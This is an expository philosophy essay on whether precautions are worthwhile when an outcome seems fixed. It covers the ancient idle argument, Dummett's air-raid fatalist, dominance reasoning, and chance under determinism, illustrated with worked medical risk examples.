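# Is it worth lowering the chance of harm when the outcome looks fixed?

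## What does it mean to lower a chance, and in what ways can an outcome be fixed?

A seat belt makes death in a crash less likely without guaranteeing survival, and most people think that is reason enough to wear one. Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether this reason still holds when the outcome seems settled in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* quotes Aristotle's remark that if everything happened of necessity "there would be no need to deliberate or to take trouble". An outcome can also seem fixed because of the laws of physics, what other people will do anyway, the weight of the evidence, or the length of time in which things can go wrong.

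A man with a heart condition has a 20% risk of dying within the year, and a treatment would lower it to 15%. His doctor recommends the treatment, but his sister doesn't see the point. She says that he will either die this year or he won't, and that nobody ever dies 15%. She could be making any of several objections. To tell them apart, we need to know what the percentages measure, what it means for a treatment to make a difference, and in what sense she might think the outcome is settled.

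### What the percentages measure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three meanings of "probability". It can mean how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, as when seismological data make a major earthquake in California likely this decade. It can mean how confident a particular person is. It can also be a property of a physical system that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. For example, a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year.

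A credence is a person's degree of belief in something, given their evidence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A chance is a probability in the world that does not depend on what anyone believes. A doctor's credence that her patient will die this year might be 0.2. If a scan tomorrow showed a badly narrowed artery, her credence might rise to 0.5, though the artery is just as narrow today. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, held that science needs both notions and that neither can replace the other.

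It is harder to say whether the patient has a chance of dying that is separate from the doctor's credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, some philosophers maintain that if the past and the laws of nature settle everything, there are no chances strictly between 0 and 1. On that view, the treatment's reduction from 0.20 to 0.15 could only be a change in somebody's estimate. Others think deterministic laws are compatible with intermediate chances.

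Doctors mostly work without deciding this. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial, defines a risk as the probability of an outcome, and calculates it by dividing the number of people who have the outcome by the total number of people. If 20 of every 100 patients die within the year without treatment and 15 of every 100 die with it, the risks are 20% and 15%. The risk reduction is the risk of harm without the action minus the risk with it, which here is 5 percentage points.

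Medical papers often report the same result as a relative risk reduction, which is a more impressive 25% because the treatment removes a quarter of the risk. *Relative risk reduction is not enough* explains that the two figures need to appear together because relative effects often carry over from one group of patients to another, while the absolute reduction depends on the initial risk. If the treatment also removes a quarter of the risk for a healthier man, whose risk of death is 0.4%, his absolute reduction is 0.1 points. The number of people doctors must treat to prevent one death is the inverse of the absolute reduction, so it is 20 for patients like the first man and 1,000 for patients like the second.

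It is hard to say exactly what "with the action" and "without the action" mean. If mostly fit people accept a treatment, the treated will die less often than the untreated even if the treatment has no effect. The patient needs to know how likely he is to die supposing he takes the treatment, and decision theorists disagree about how to define that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the two main proposals. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. Causal decision theory adds up the probabilities of the states of the world, outside the person's control, in which the act would lead to the outcome. The two normally give the same number for a patient whose choice is no sign of how ill he is, so one can read the 20% and the 15% either way.

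### Expected value and making a difference

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 whether or not it rains, because she stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it is worth 0 if she gets wet and 10 if she walks dry with free hands, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should therefore take the umbrella, even though it will either rain or not and she will wish she had left it at home if the day is dry.

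For the patient, let surviving the year be worth 100 and dying be worth 0.

- Without the treatment: 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 = 80.
- With the treatment: 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 = 85.

The treatment adds 5, which is the risk reduction (0.05) multiplied by what is at stake (100). If side effects subtract 2 on the same scale however things turn out, he still comes out ahead, at 83 against 80, but if they subtract 7, he comes out behind. So one has to know how strongly he prefers living with side effects to dying, not only that he does. The prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends is that one should choose the act with the highest expected value, where "value" means the person's own utility. It has critics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four sources of trouble for it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard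 to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

The sister still can't tell from this whether the treatment will do anything for her brother. An action makes a difference to a harm if the harm would have occurred without it and does not occur with it, or the reverse. This is close to one common idea of a cause. Lewis wrote in 1973 that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). A treatment can lower the risk of death without making a difference in this sense. The man may take it and live when he would have lived anyway, or he may take it and still die.

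Lewis saw that the strict test gives odd results where chance is involved. Suppose someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter beside a radioactive source, so that the bomb explodes if the counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes. A dial sets how many clicks are enough, and at its original setting an explosion is very unlikely. A second person turns the dial to a setting that makes an explosion much more likely, and the bomb goes off. We can't say that the bomb wouldn't have exploded if the dial had been left alone, because it might have. Lewis still wanted to count turning the dial as a cause, so he proposed a looser condition, under which an event depends causally on an act if the chance of the event would have been much smaller without the act.

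A person can lower the chance of a harm without changing whether it occurs. It is an open question whether they should care about lowering the chance or about changing the outcome.

### Five ways for an outcome to be fixed

The sister thinks that her brother's fate is in some way settled. There are at least five things she could have in mind.

She could mean that there is already a truth about it. If someone said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National, it is natural to think that he was right, and right in 1972, before the race took place. By the same reasoning it is either true today that the patient will die this year or true today that he won't. Fixity of this kind involves no claim about causes and none about what anybody knows. The argument for futility that it invites is that if it is already true that he will die, nothing can make it false, so treating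 him is pointless. (The ancient version, about whether a sick man should call a doctor, goes by the name of the idle argument.)

Or she could be thinking of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, Ted sees that the football is on and goes to the fridge for a beer. If determinism is true, the state of the whole world in 1900, together with the laws, entails that he goes. The state of only part of the world wouldn't be enough, because a disturbance from far away could arrive in the meantime and stop him. The argument is then that nobody can change the past or the laws, that these settle whether the patient dies, and that nobody can therefore change whether the patient dies.

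People often call both of these arguments fatalism, though philosophers usually reserve that word for the view that we can't do anything other than what we actually do. The fatalism relevant to precautions is the view that acting to change an outcome is pointless because the outcome is settled. A fatalist of this sort can start from any of the five kinds of fixity.

Some outcomes would come about whatever any one person did. If you don't buy the last seat for a popular concert, the next person in the queue will. In a common example from the literature on causation, two assassins shoot a dictator at the same moment. The shots overdetermine the death, which means that each is sufficient to cause it, so removing one would not change the outcome. In Lewis's case of pre-emption, assassin A fires, and assassin B, who had also taken aim, sees her pull the trigger and holds back. If A had not fired,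 B would have, and the dictator would still have died. Similarly, a shopkeeper in the patient's town might wonder whether to stop selling the patient cigarettes when the shop next door stocks the same brand. The shopkeeper's argument is that the harm will happen whether or not he contributes, so his contribution does not matter.

An outcome can also be nearly certain on the evidence. A football team that is five goals down with ten minutes left is going to lose, as far as anyone can tell. This kind of certainty is a degree of belief, and someone with better information may rightly be less sure. A 20% risk is far too low to fit this case, so the example has to be a sicker man, whose doctors put his risk of dying this year at 99.9% and who could lower it to 99.8%. Someone might think that effort on so small a chance is wasted, because he will almost certainly die whatever anyone tries.

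Finally, a danger may keep coming back. A house with a 1% risk of flooding each year will probably stay dry this year. But if the risk stays at 1% and the years are independent, the probability of at least one flood over *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 26% over thirty years, 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. Similarly, the radium atom's 0.0004 chance of decaying each year compounds to about 98% over ten thousand years, and the patient will eventually die of some cause. The argument is that lowering the chance of harm now only delays it, since it will happen sooner or later.

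### Why an answer to one need not answer another

An outcome can be fixed in one of these ways but not in another. It may have been true in 1972 that Red Rum would win, even though the evidence at the time left his victory far from certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that determinism and predictability don't imply each other. Work on chaotic systems shows that even a small part of a deterministic world may be impossible for anyone inside it to forecast. Conversely, on a common reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a particular atom will decay, yet physicists predict half-lives to many decimal places.

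Determinism also doesn't mean that things will happen whatever people do. If Ted's trip to the fridge was determined, it doesn't follow that the beer would have reached the sofa without him. By contrast, the dictator would have died without A's shot as long as B stood ready to fire, and this doesn't require determinism, since both assassins might have been free to go home until the last second. His death was fixed only with respect to each assassin's choice alone, because he would have lived if neither had acted. A flood at the house by the river is nearly certain over five centuries but improbable in any given year.

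If a logician showed that statements about next year are not yet true or false, that would remove the premise of the first argument, but the losing team would still be five goals down. Similarly, the shop next door would still sell cigarettes even if physicists established that the world is not deterministic.

The arguments also differ in how much they would prove. If the arguments from truth and from determinism work, they count against every precaution, including looking both ways before crossing a road. The other three depend on whether someone else is ready to take your place, how strong the evidence of disaster is, and whether the danger returns at the same strength after each escape. A person can consistently accept one of these three for one harm and reject it for another.

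The question has become pressing for artificial intelligence (AI), where capabilities have risen steeply and firms compete to build the next system. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation, so holding a technology back can only delay it. Their claim is about which technologies arise, but some people go further and conclude that work on making AI safe cannot matter. They might reason that rival firms are ready to step in, that disaster is nearly certain, or both.

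## If it is already true what will happen, are precautions pointless?

The idle argument is about a sick person who wonders whether to call a doctor. Cicero reports it in *De fato* (*On Fate*), which he wrote in 44 BCE, and the Christian theologian Origen reports it again in *Against Celsus* in 248 CE. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism, Hugh Rice sets it out roughly as follows:

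1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are either fated to recover or fated not to recover.
4. Therefore it is futile to call a doctor.

Some ancient versions drop the word "fated", so the third line becomes just that you will recover or you won't. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a theory of fate. It also isn't specific to illness. In the chapter *Fatalism*, Gabriel Uzquiano replaces recovery with any outcome and calling a doctor with any action, and the argument keeps the same form.

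The people who made this argument in antiquity used it to attack the Stoics, not to recommend inaction. The Stoics held that fate, a web of causes, settles everything that happens. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (Hildebrandt, 2022) explains that the critics thought this doctrine would make all action useless, and that this was reason enough to reject it. The Stoics couldn't deny that everything is fated one way or the other, so they had to find the mistake elsewhere in the argument.

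The last line does not follow from the premises alone. They entail only that either you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, or you will fail to recover whether or not you call one. Uzquiano points out that concluding that calling is futile requires a further premise, that if either of these is so, there is no use in calling. Whether that premise is true depends on what "whether or not" means, which is the subject of most of the later debate. The premise sounds hard to deny because there seems to be no reason to pay a doctor if you will get better with or without one.

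### Chrysippus's reply

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BCE, answered that you may be fated to recover as a result of seeing the doctor. In that case the visit and the recovery are fated together, or "co-fated", and it doesn't follow that you would recover without the visit. Cicero gives two examples. Laius was fated to be killed by his son, but this couldn't happen unless he slept with a woman. And if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it would be silly to say that he will wrestle there whether or not he has an opponent.

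Neither example is quite like the doctor, because people often recover without medical help, but nobody can wrestle without an opponent. Hildebrandt concludes that Chrysippus must have meant more generally that whatever is needed to bring an outcome about in the actual course of events is fated along with it, even if the outcome could have come about another way. On her account, the mistake in the idle argument is to treat only the milestones in a person's life as fated, when the steps between them are fated too.

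Chrysippus claimed only that recovery *may* depend on the doctor. A patient with a common cold will probably get better just as fast whether or not he calls one, and Chrysippus gives him no reason to think otherwise. The patient has to find out from medicine whether doctors can help with colds, but logic can't show him that doctors never help anyone.

Rice says Chrysippus's reply "seems exactly right". But he also considers a generalised version of the argument without the word "fated", and says it is "not at all clear where exactly it would go wrong". We can be sure that an argument fails without knowing which step is wrong, if we can see how its premises might be true and its conclusion false.

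### Is there a truth yet?

One could reject the premise that it is already true what will happen. On one reading, Aristotle thought that "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is neither true nor false today. But this view implies that someone who predicted Red Rum's victory in 1972 wasn't right when he predicted it, which is hard to believe.

Denying that statements about the future are already true or false may not defeat the fatalist. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, noticed that people who deny this usually add that the statement will become true or false when the time comes. The fatalist can then start from "Either it is going to become true that you recover or it is going to become false" and argue as before. To block this argument, we would have to deny that anyone can talk about what will actually happen, as opposed to how things are tending now. Dummett thought most people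 would find that denial unacceptable, though he admitted that it isn't easy to refute.

Another response accepts that it is already true what will happen, but denies that this removes our power to affect it. Rice gives the example of John, who shaved one morning. It is true that he shaved, and nobody can make a true statement false, so John may seem to have had no power not to shave. Rice answers that John needed only the power to leave his razor in the drawer. If he had left it there, "John shaved that morning" would have been false all along, so he would not have had to change a statement from true to false.

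Uzquiano similarly distinguishes changing the future from affecting it. Nobody can change the future, in the sense of making something that will happen not happen, but people affect it all the time because their actions are among the causes of what happens.

### The air raid

According to Dummett, a version of the idle argument was popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. As you set off for the shelter after the siren sounds, a fatalist tells you that either you are going to die in this raid or you aren't. If you are, any precautions won't work. If you aren't, they will be unnecessary. So there is no point in taking any. People even applied this to single bombs, saying that there was no point in hiding if a bomb had your number on it and no need to hide if it didn't.

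Dummett accepts that precautions are "ineffective" if you die in the raid, since whatever you did failed to save you. He objects to the fatalist's claim that they are "superfluous" if you survive. The fatalist infers "If you take no precautions, you will survive" from "You will survive", and then concludes that precautions can't be what saves you.

The meaning of "if" matters here. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever B is true. On this reading, the fatalist can infer "If you take no precautions, you will survive" from "You will survive".

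Suppose you are going to take shelter and survive. On this reading, "If you take no precautions, you will survive" is true. "If you take no precautions, you will die" is also true, because you are going to take precautions and so the "if" clause is false. Both sentences are true of anyone who takes precautions, even though they sound contradictory. So the fatalist can't use the first to show that the shelter does nothing, since it may also be true that you will die if you don't go there.

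The fatalist could insist on a stronger "if", so that the sentence means you would survive the raid even in the open. Then the shelter would be superfluous. But he could no longer infer the sentence from "You will survive", since you may survive only because you will be in the shelter. He therefore needs the weak "if" to infer the sentence and the strong one to conclude that the shelter is superfluous. Dummett preferred to argue with the weak "if" because the strong one is notoriously difficult to explain.

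Dummett also proposes a test for whether precautions can be effective. They pass if it is true both that you will survive if you take them and that you will die if you don't. With the weak "if", this test is far too easy to pass. Suppose you put on a lucky tie before the raid and survive. It is then true that you survive if you wear the tie. Because you do wear it, it is also true that you die if you don't, so the tie passes the test as easily as the shelter does.

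The fatalist's inference is still invalid, but we can't use the logic of "if" to decide which precautions to take. We need evidence, such as evidence that people in shelters survive raids more often than people outside.

### Stalnaker and Bledin on the same argument

Robert Stalnaker thought that "if" in ordinary English is stronger than the "if" of elementary logic. His 1975 paper *Indicative Conditionals* begins with an inference about a crime: the culprit is the butler or the gardener, so if it wasn't the butler, it was the gardener. This is compelling, but if we call it valid, we have to accept that the ordinary "if" is the weaker one from logic, with all its odd results. Stalnaker answered that the inference is reasonable but not valid. Someone who is in a position to assert the premise, while both men are still suspects, can go on to accept the conclusion. But the premise could be true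 because the butler did it, while the conclusion is false.

Charlow's *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* quotes him saying the same about the air raid, that the fatalist's sub-arguments are "reasonable, but not valid". While we suppose that you will survive, we set aside every way the raid could go in which you die. In the remaining possibilities, you survive even if you take no precautions. When we drop the supposition, the possibilities in which you die in the street come back, and we no longer have grounds for saying that you will survive without precautions. The fatalist argues by cases that precautions are pointless, because they are pointless if you die and pointless if you survive. Arguing by cases is safe if the conclusion strictly follows in each case, but not if it is only reasonable to accept while we are supposing that case.

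Uzquiano gives the example of writing a book this summer. If we take it for granted that he will write it, we may agree that he will do so even if he sets no time aside for writing. We won't agree to that if we leave open whether he will write the book.

Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, a conference paper that preceded his 2020 journal article of the same title, gives the fatalist a better argument. If you are going to die in the raid, you are better off staying where you are, because you won't have cut your supper short. If you are going to survive, you are again better off staying, because you will live and finish your supper. So whether or not you are going to die, you are better off staying, and from this the fatalist concludes that you are better off staying.

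Bledin accepts every step of this argument except the last, and uses an example to explain why. Grandma Rose has two orange cats and a grey one, and Grandma Pearl has two grey cats and an orange one. One of the six cats is missing, and each is equally likely to be the missing one. The probability that the missing cat is orange is two in three if it is Rose's and one in three if it is Pearl's. Either way, orange and grey are not equally likely. But as long as we don't know who lost a cat, the two colors are equally likely, because three of the six cats are orange.

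Concluding something because it follows in either case is safe with other sentences. If either Rose or Pearl lost a cat, and a fireman is on the way in either case, then a fireman is on the way. According to Bledin, this reasoning can fail for claims about what is likely or what someone is better off doing, because these depend on the information we use to judge them. "You are better off staying" is right given the information that you will die, and also given the information that you will survive. But you have neither piece of information when the siren goes, so it doesn't follow that you are better off staying.

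Charlow discusses a smoker who reasons in the same way: if I get cancer, it's better to smoke, and if I don't, it's better to smoke, so it's better to smoke. He presents this as a puzzle about *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". Bledin disagrees that *modus ponens* is to blame, because "whether or not you are going to die" expresses a question, and the fatalist hasn't supplied an answer.

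Stalnaker and Bledin find the fatalist's mistake at different steps of the argument, partly because they analyse different sentences. Stalnaker's fatalist says that precautions are pointless, which is hard to accept even if we suppose that you will survive, since the shelter may be what saves you. As Charlow puts it, "Reasonable precautions always have a point, namely, the reduction of risk." Bledin's fatalist says only that you are better off staying, which sounds right once we suppose that the outcome is known. So we can object to Stalnaker's fatalist within each of the two cases, but to Bledin's only when he combines them.

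### Better in every column

Bledin's fatalist is using a pattern of reasoning that decision theorists call dominance: if one option is better than another in every state of the world, choose it. Let death cost 1,000 and going to the shelter cost 1. The fatalist's table of losses is then:

| | You die in the raid | You survive |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | 1,001 | 1 |
| Stay at supper | 1,000 | 0 |

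Staying is better by 1 in both columns, so it seems that you should stay and needn't ask how likely you are to die.

Dominance reasoning is often sound. If two shops sell the same umbrella at different prices, the cheaper one is the better buy whether or not it rains. The reasoning works here because your choice of shop doesn't affect the weather, whereas going to the shelter does affect whether you die in the raid.

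Richard Jeffrey takes up dominance in the opening chapter of *The Logic of Decision*, in a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". His own theory avoids the fallacy by the way it calculates the value of an act. An earlier theory, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability of the state, P(S), and this probability doesn't vary with the act. As the encyclopedia article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains, Jeffrey used the probability of the state given the act, P(S | A), instead:

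value of A = Σ P(S | A) × value of (A and S)

Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, counts this as an improvement on Savage because it covers cases in which states and acts are probabilistically dependent. The air raid is such a case. Suppose the risk of death is 1% in the shelter and 5% outside. The expected losses are:

- Shelter: 0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1 = 11.
- Supper: 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 0 = 50.

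Going to the shelter lowers the risk of death by four percentage points, which reduces your expected loss by 40. The trip itself adds 1, so you come out 39 ahead. The fatalist's table correctly shows that staying is better by 1 in each column, but he compared the options one column at a time, as though your choice had no effect on how probable each column was. If the risk of death were the same number *p* in the shelter and outside, the expected loss would be 1,000*p* + 1 for going and 1,000*p* for staying, so staying would be better for any value of *p*. The fatalist's conclusion depends on the risk being the same in both places, though he never claims that it is.

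We can also redraw the table so that the columns don't depend on what you do. Bledin does this by sorting raids according to bomb size. A large bomb kills you wherever you are, and a small one kills you only if you are outside. If the chance of a large bomb is 1% and the chance of a small one is 4%, the risks of death are the same as before.

| | Large bomb (1%) | Small bomb (4%) | No bomb nearby (95%) |
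|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | 1,001 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay at supper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Staying is still better by 1 if a large bomb or no bomb falls, but worse by 999 if a small bomb falls, so neither option dominates. The expected losses are again 11 for going and 50 for staying. In the fatalist's table, a raid with a small bomb belongs under "You die" if you stay and under "You survive" if you go, so the two entries in a column don't describe the same raids.

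Bledin treats the three possibilities as equally likely and assigns a value of 100 to life, −100 to death and −1 to the effort of taking shelter. Sheltering then has an expected value of about 32, compared with about −33 for not sheltering.

Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian who wrote around 200 CE, argued against believing in fate by comparing the consequences of being wrong either way. Suppose we can't tell whether everything is fated. If everything is fated and we believe it isn't, we err only in words, because we will do what we were always going to do. But if we wrongly believe that everything is fated, we may leave undone many things that we ought to have done.

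Alexander doesn't make the fatalist's mistake, because believing in fate doesn't make it any more likely that everything is fated. But Hildebrandt points out that he weighs only the dangers of the two beliefs and leaves out their possible advantages. A Stoic could say, for example, that people are happier when they desire only what actually happens. Alexander's argument also works only if belief in fate makes people lazy. Hildebrandt doubts that many people would fall for the idle argument, though she thinks some might lose the will to try if they doubted that they controlled their own actions.

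### When the fatalist is right

Dummett tells a story about a tribe whose young men go away for six days to hunt lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two and spend two on the way home. The chief dances the whole time to make them brave, even on the last two days, when the hunt is already over. In his experience the young men have tended to be brave when he danced to the end, so he thinks that dancing makes it more probable, though not certain, that they were brave.

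He stops once the observers return with their report. He may realise that they could be lying or mistaken, but if he thinks this unlikely enough, more dancing would make no significant difference to the probability that the young men were brave, so he has no motive to go on.

The chief is right about when to stop dancing, even though he is wrong about what dances do. Philosophers disagree about whether it could ever be rational to try to bring about something in the past. Garrett (2020), in *Michael Dummett, Reasons to Act, and Bringing About the Past*, reconstructs two arguments that it could not, and accepts Dummett's reply to only one of them.

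Bledin allows that the fatalist would also be right about someone who already knew how the raid would end. But it is hard to know that without relying on your own plans. If you are confident of surviving because you intend to be in the shelter, you lose your grounds for confidence as soon as you decide to stay at supper.

The fatalist can also be right about people who don't know the outcome. Suppose the bombs are so heavy that the shelter gives no protection, and the risk of death is 5% both inside and outside. The expected losses are then 51 for going and 50 for staying, so it is better to stay and finish your supper. With these losses, the shelter is worth the walk only if it lowers the risk of death by more than 0.1 percentage points. Finding out whether it does requires checking how thick its roof is and how large the bombs are.

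## What does lowering a chance amount to if everything is determined?

Walking to the shelter during the air raid was worthwhile because it lowered the risk of death from 5% to 1%. A determinist might ask what risk there was to lower. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settle the path of every bomb, and where you will be standing when one lands, before the siren goes. Likewise, the treatment is supposed to lower the heart patient's risk from 20% to 15%, but on this view the state of the world tonight already settles whether he will die.

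Chrysippus's reply to the idle argument still works here, since the treatment may be one of the causes of the man's survival. But the reply doesn't explain what the five percentage points are. They might be a fact about the man's body or only reflect how little his doctor knows about it.

### Are there chances in a determined world?

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis connected chance with credence by a rule that he called the Principal Principle. If you know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, your credence in heads should be 0.5, and it should stay at 0.5 if you then learn that the last six tosses were heads. More exactly, let C be a reasonable initial credence function, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and let E be any evidence that is "admissible" at t. Then:

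C(A | X and E) = x

Evidence is admissible if it bears on whether A happens only by bearing on A's chance. The coin's earlier tosses are admissible, but a crystal ball that reliably shows how the coin will land is not. Anyone who had such a ball would have to decide whether to go by the chances alone or by everything she knew. Price (2011) compares that conflict with the one between causal and evidential decision theory.

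Lewis counted the laws and the whole history of the world up to time t as admissible evidence. In a deterministic world, the two together entail either that the coin will land heads or that it won't. Someone who took both into account would have a credence of 1 or 0 in heads, so by the Principal Principle the chance must also be 1 or 0. Lewis accepted this. He allowed that people in a deterministic world could talk usefully about the chance of heads, but he thought such a chance was counterfeit because it depended on what they could find out. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) likewise takes a deterministic theory to assign every event a chance of 1 or 0 given the initial conditions.

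Jonathan Schaffer argued for the same conclusion in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007), using several other requirements that chance is supposed to meet. One is that if an event has some chance of happening, it should be possible given the same past and laws. In a deterministic world, only what actually happens is possible in that sense.

Others have defended chances between 0 and 1 in deterministic worlds, including Barry Loewer in *Determinism and Chance* (2001). Classical mechanics is deterministic, but it allows rare arrangements of molecules in which an ice cube in warm water would grow. To explain why ice cubes melt, physicists add a probability distribution over the ways the molecules might have been arranged at the beginning. Lewis himself held that the laws of nature are the statements that best combine simplicity with information about what happens. Loewer argues that the distribution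 should therefore count as a law, because it adds a lot of information and very little complication. The probabilities that follow from it would then be as objective as anything else in physics.

Jenann Ismael adds in *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) that nobody can do without such probabilities. We never know the complete state of a system and its surroundings, so deterministic equations alone yield hardly any testable predictions.

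Luke Glynn (2010) looks instead at sciences such as genetics. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive gene, their child has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies. Geneticists could call this a law without waiting for physicists to refute determinism. Glynn concludes that chances are relative to a level of description. The child's chance is one in four at the level of genetics, and 0 or 1 at the level of particles. These don't conflict, just as a car's speed relative to the road doesn't conflict with its speed relative to the lorry beside it.

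This dispute makes little difference to the patient. If Lewis and Schaffer are right, his 20% risk of dying is a credence that his test results support. If Glynn is right, it may also be a chance at the level of medicine. Neither view gives his doctor a reason to replace 20% with 0 or 1, because she doesn't know whether he will die. Determinism is also compatible with 200 deaths among 1,000 similar patients.

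### Sorting a thousand patients

Take 1,000 patients whose age, symptoms and test results match this man's. If determinism is true, there is an answer for each of them to the question of whether he would die this year without the treatment. There is also an answer to the question of whether he would die with it. That makes four groups:

- The saved would die without the treatment and live with it.
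- The killed would live without it and die with it, perhaps from an allergic reaction.
- The doomed would die either way.
- The safe would live either way.

If nobody takes the treatment, 200 people die, counting those it would have saved and those who would die either way. If everybody takes it, 150 people die, counting those it kills and those who would die either way.

saved + doomed = 200

killed + doomed = 150

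Subtract one line from the other and the doomed drop out:

saved − killed = 50

Dividing by 1,000 turns the numbers of patients into probabilities for one patient picked at random:

risk reduction = P(saved by the treatment) − P(killed by it) = 0.05

Since P(killed) can't be less than 0, P(saved) can't be less than 0.05. It can be a good deal more, because the same two risks are compatible with very different mixtures of patients:

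| Saved | Killed | Doomed | Safe | Deaths without treatment | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 150 | 800 | 200 | 150 |
| 80 | 30 | 120 | 770 | 200 | 150 |
| 200 | 150 | 0 | 650 | 200 | 150 |

The doctor can't tell which row she is in just from knowing that the risk falls from 20% to 15%. If she has good reason to think the drug never kills anyone, she can use the top row, where the probability that it saves this man is exactly 5%. An operation that some patients don't survive belongs in a lower row.

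The man's sister is right that nobody ever dies 15%, but that doesn't help her case. The treatment reduces the number of deaths from 200 to 150, so at least 50 of these men would die without it and live with it, and her brother may be one of them. In a determined world, no action *only* lowers a chance. For each person, it prevents the harm, causes it or makes no difference, and the 5% reflects our uncertainty about which.

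The expected value is the same as before. If surviving is worth 100, being saved is a gain of 100 and being killed is a loss of 100, so the treatment is worth 100 × (P(saved) − P(killed)) = 5, whichever row is correct. Someone who cares only about making a difference, and not about probabilities for their own sake, therefore has as much reason to recommend the treatment as someone who wants the risk to be lower.

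This assumes that the 20% and the 15% are the risks the same people would face without the treatment and with it, not the death rates of men who refused it and men who chose it. It also assumes that one man's treatment does not affect another man's outcome. That is reasonable for heart disease but not for vaccines, because vaccinating one person also protects other people.

The man must also have no reason to think he is unusual. If a scan shows that his arteries are too hard for the drug to work, his own probability of being saved drops well below 5%, although the table for all 1,000 patients doesn't change.

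The assumption that each man belongs to exactly one group is harder to defend. "With the treatment" has to mean something specific, since an injection at nine might save a man whom an injection at noon would not. A more serious difficulty is that if a man is determined to take the treatment, the past and the laws of nature rule out his refusing it, so it is hard to say what would have happened if he had refused.

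McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, sets out the usual answer, which comes from Lewis. We consider a world that matches ours until shortly before the choice, departs from our laws just enough for the man to choose differently, and then follows them again. The departure is called a "miracle", though it might involve only a few neurons. If he would still have had the same arteries and clot, we can say he would have died.

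If the world is not deterministic, this sorting may be impossible. Suppose the men's survival depends on when certain atoms decay, much as the explosion did in Lewis's case of the bomb and the Geiger counter. Then the treatment might lower each man's chance of death from 20% to 15% even though there is no fact about whether any particular man would have died without it. An action could then lower the chance of harm without it being true that the action prevented any. So the complaint that a precaution "only" changes the odds has more force if determinism is false.

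### Best in fact and best on the evidence

In the top row of the table, 950 of the 1,000 men gain nothing from the treatment but still put up with its side effects. A doctor who could tell which men would benefit would treat only the other 50. Does the real doctor, who can't tell and treats them all, do the wrong thing 19 times out of 20?

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment uses an example to separate two senses of "ought". Someone has rolled a fair die. If it landed on one, $1,000 is in box X. Otherwise, the money is in box Y. The other box is empty, and you may take only one. The die in fact landed on one, but you don't know that. You objectively ought to take X, because the money is there. But you subjectively ought to take Y, because given what you know, the probability that the money is in Y is five in six. Decision theory is about the subjective "ought".

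One might think that the subjective "ought" just tells us to choose whatever is most likely to be best in fact. Frank Jackson's example from 1991 shows that this can't be right. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with an unpleasant skin condition. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and she has no way of telling which is which. Let a cure be worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000. The expected values are:

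- Drug A: 8.
- Drug B or drug C: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495.

She should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. B and C each have a 50% chance of being the best, so if she tried to maximize her chance of choosing the best drug, she would have to toss a coin between them.

The heart patient would make a similar mistake if he followed that rule. In the top row, there is a 95% probability that he would do better without the treatment, since he is probably one of the men for whom it makes no difference. He should still take it if the side effects are mild enough, because there is a 5% chance that it would save his life.

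A philosopher who thinks that only the objective "ought" matters could still advise Jackson's doctor to prescribe drug A. The philosopher could say that she really ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure, but that prescribing A is sensible because she can't identify the cure. The doctor wanted to know what it was sensible to do, so this reply gives her the same advice and only calls it "sensible" instead of what she "ought" to do.

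The two senses are connected, and Kment proposes a way of getting from one to the other. Imagine a version of yourself who has the same values and options but knows every fact that your decision won't affect. You can't consult this person, but you can estimate what value she would put on each option. Suppose the treatment's side effects cost 2. A fully informed version of the patient would put the gain from treatment at 98 if he is one of the saved, and at −2 if he is doomed or safe. With the top row's figures, the patient's best estimate is:

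0.05 × 98 + 0.95 × (−2) = 3

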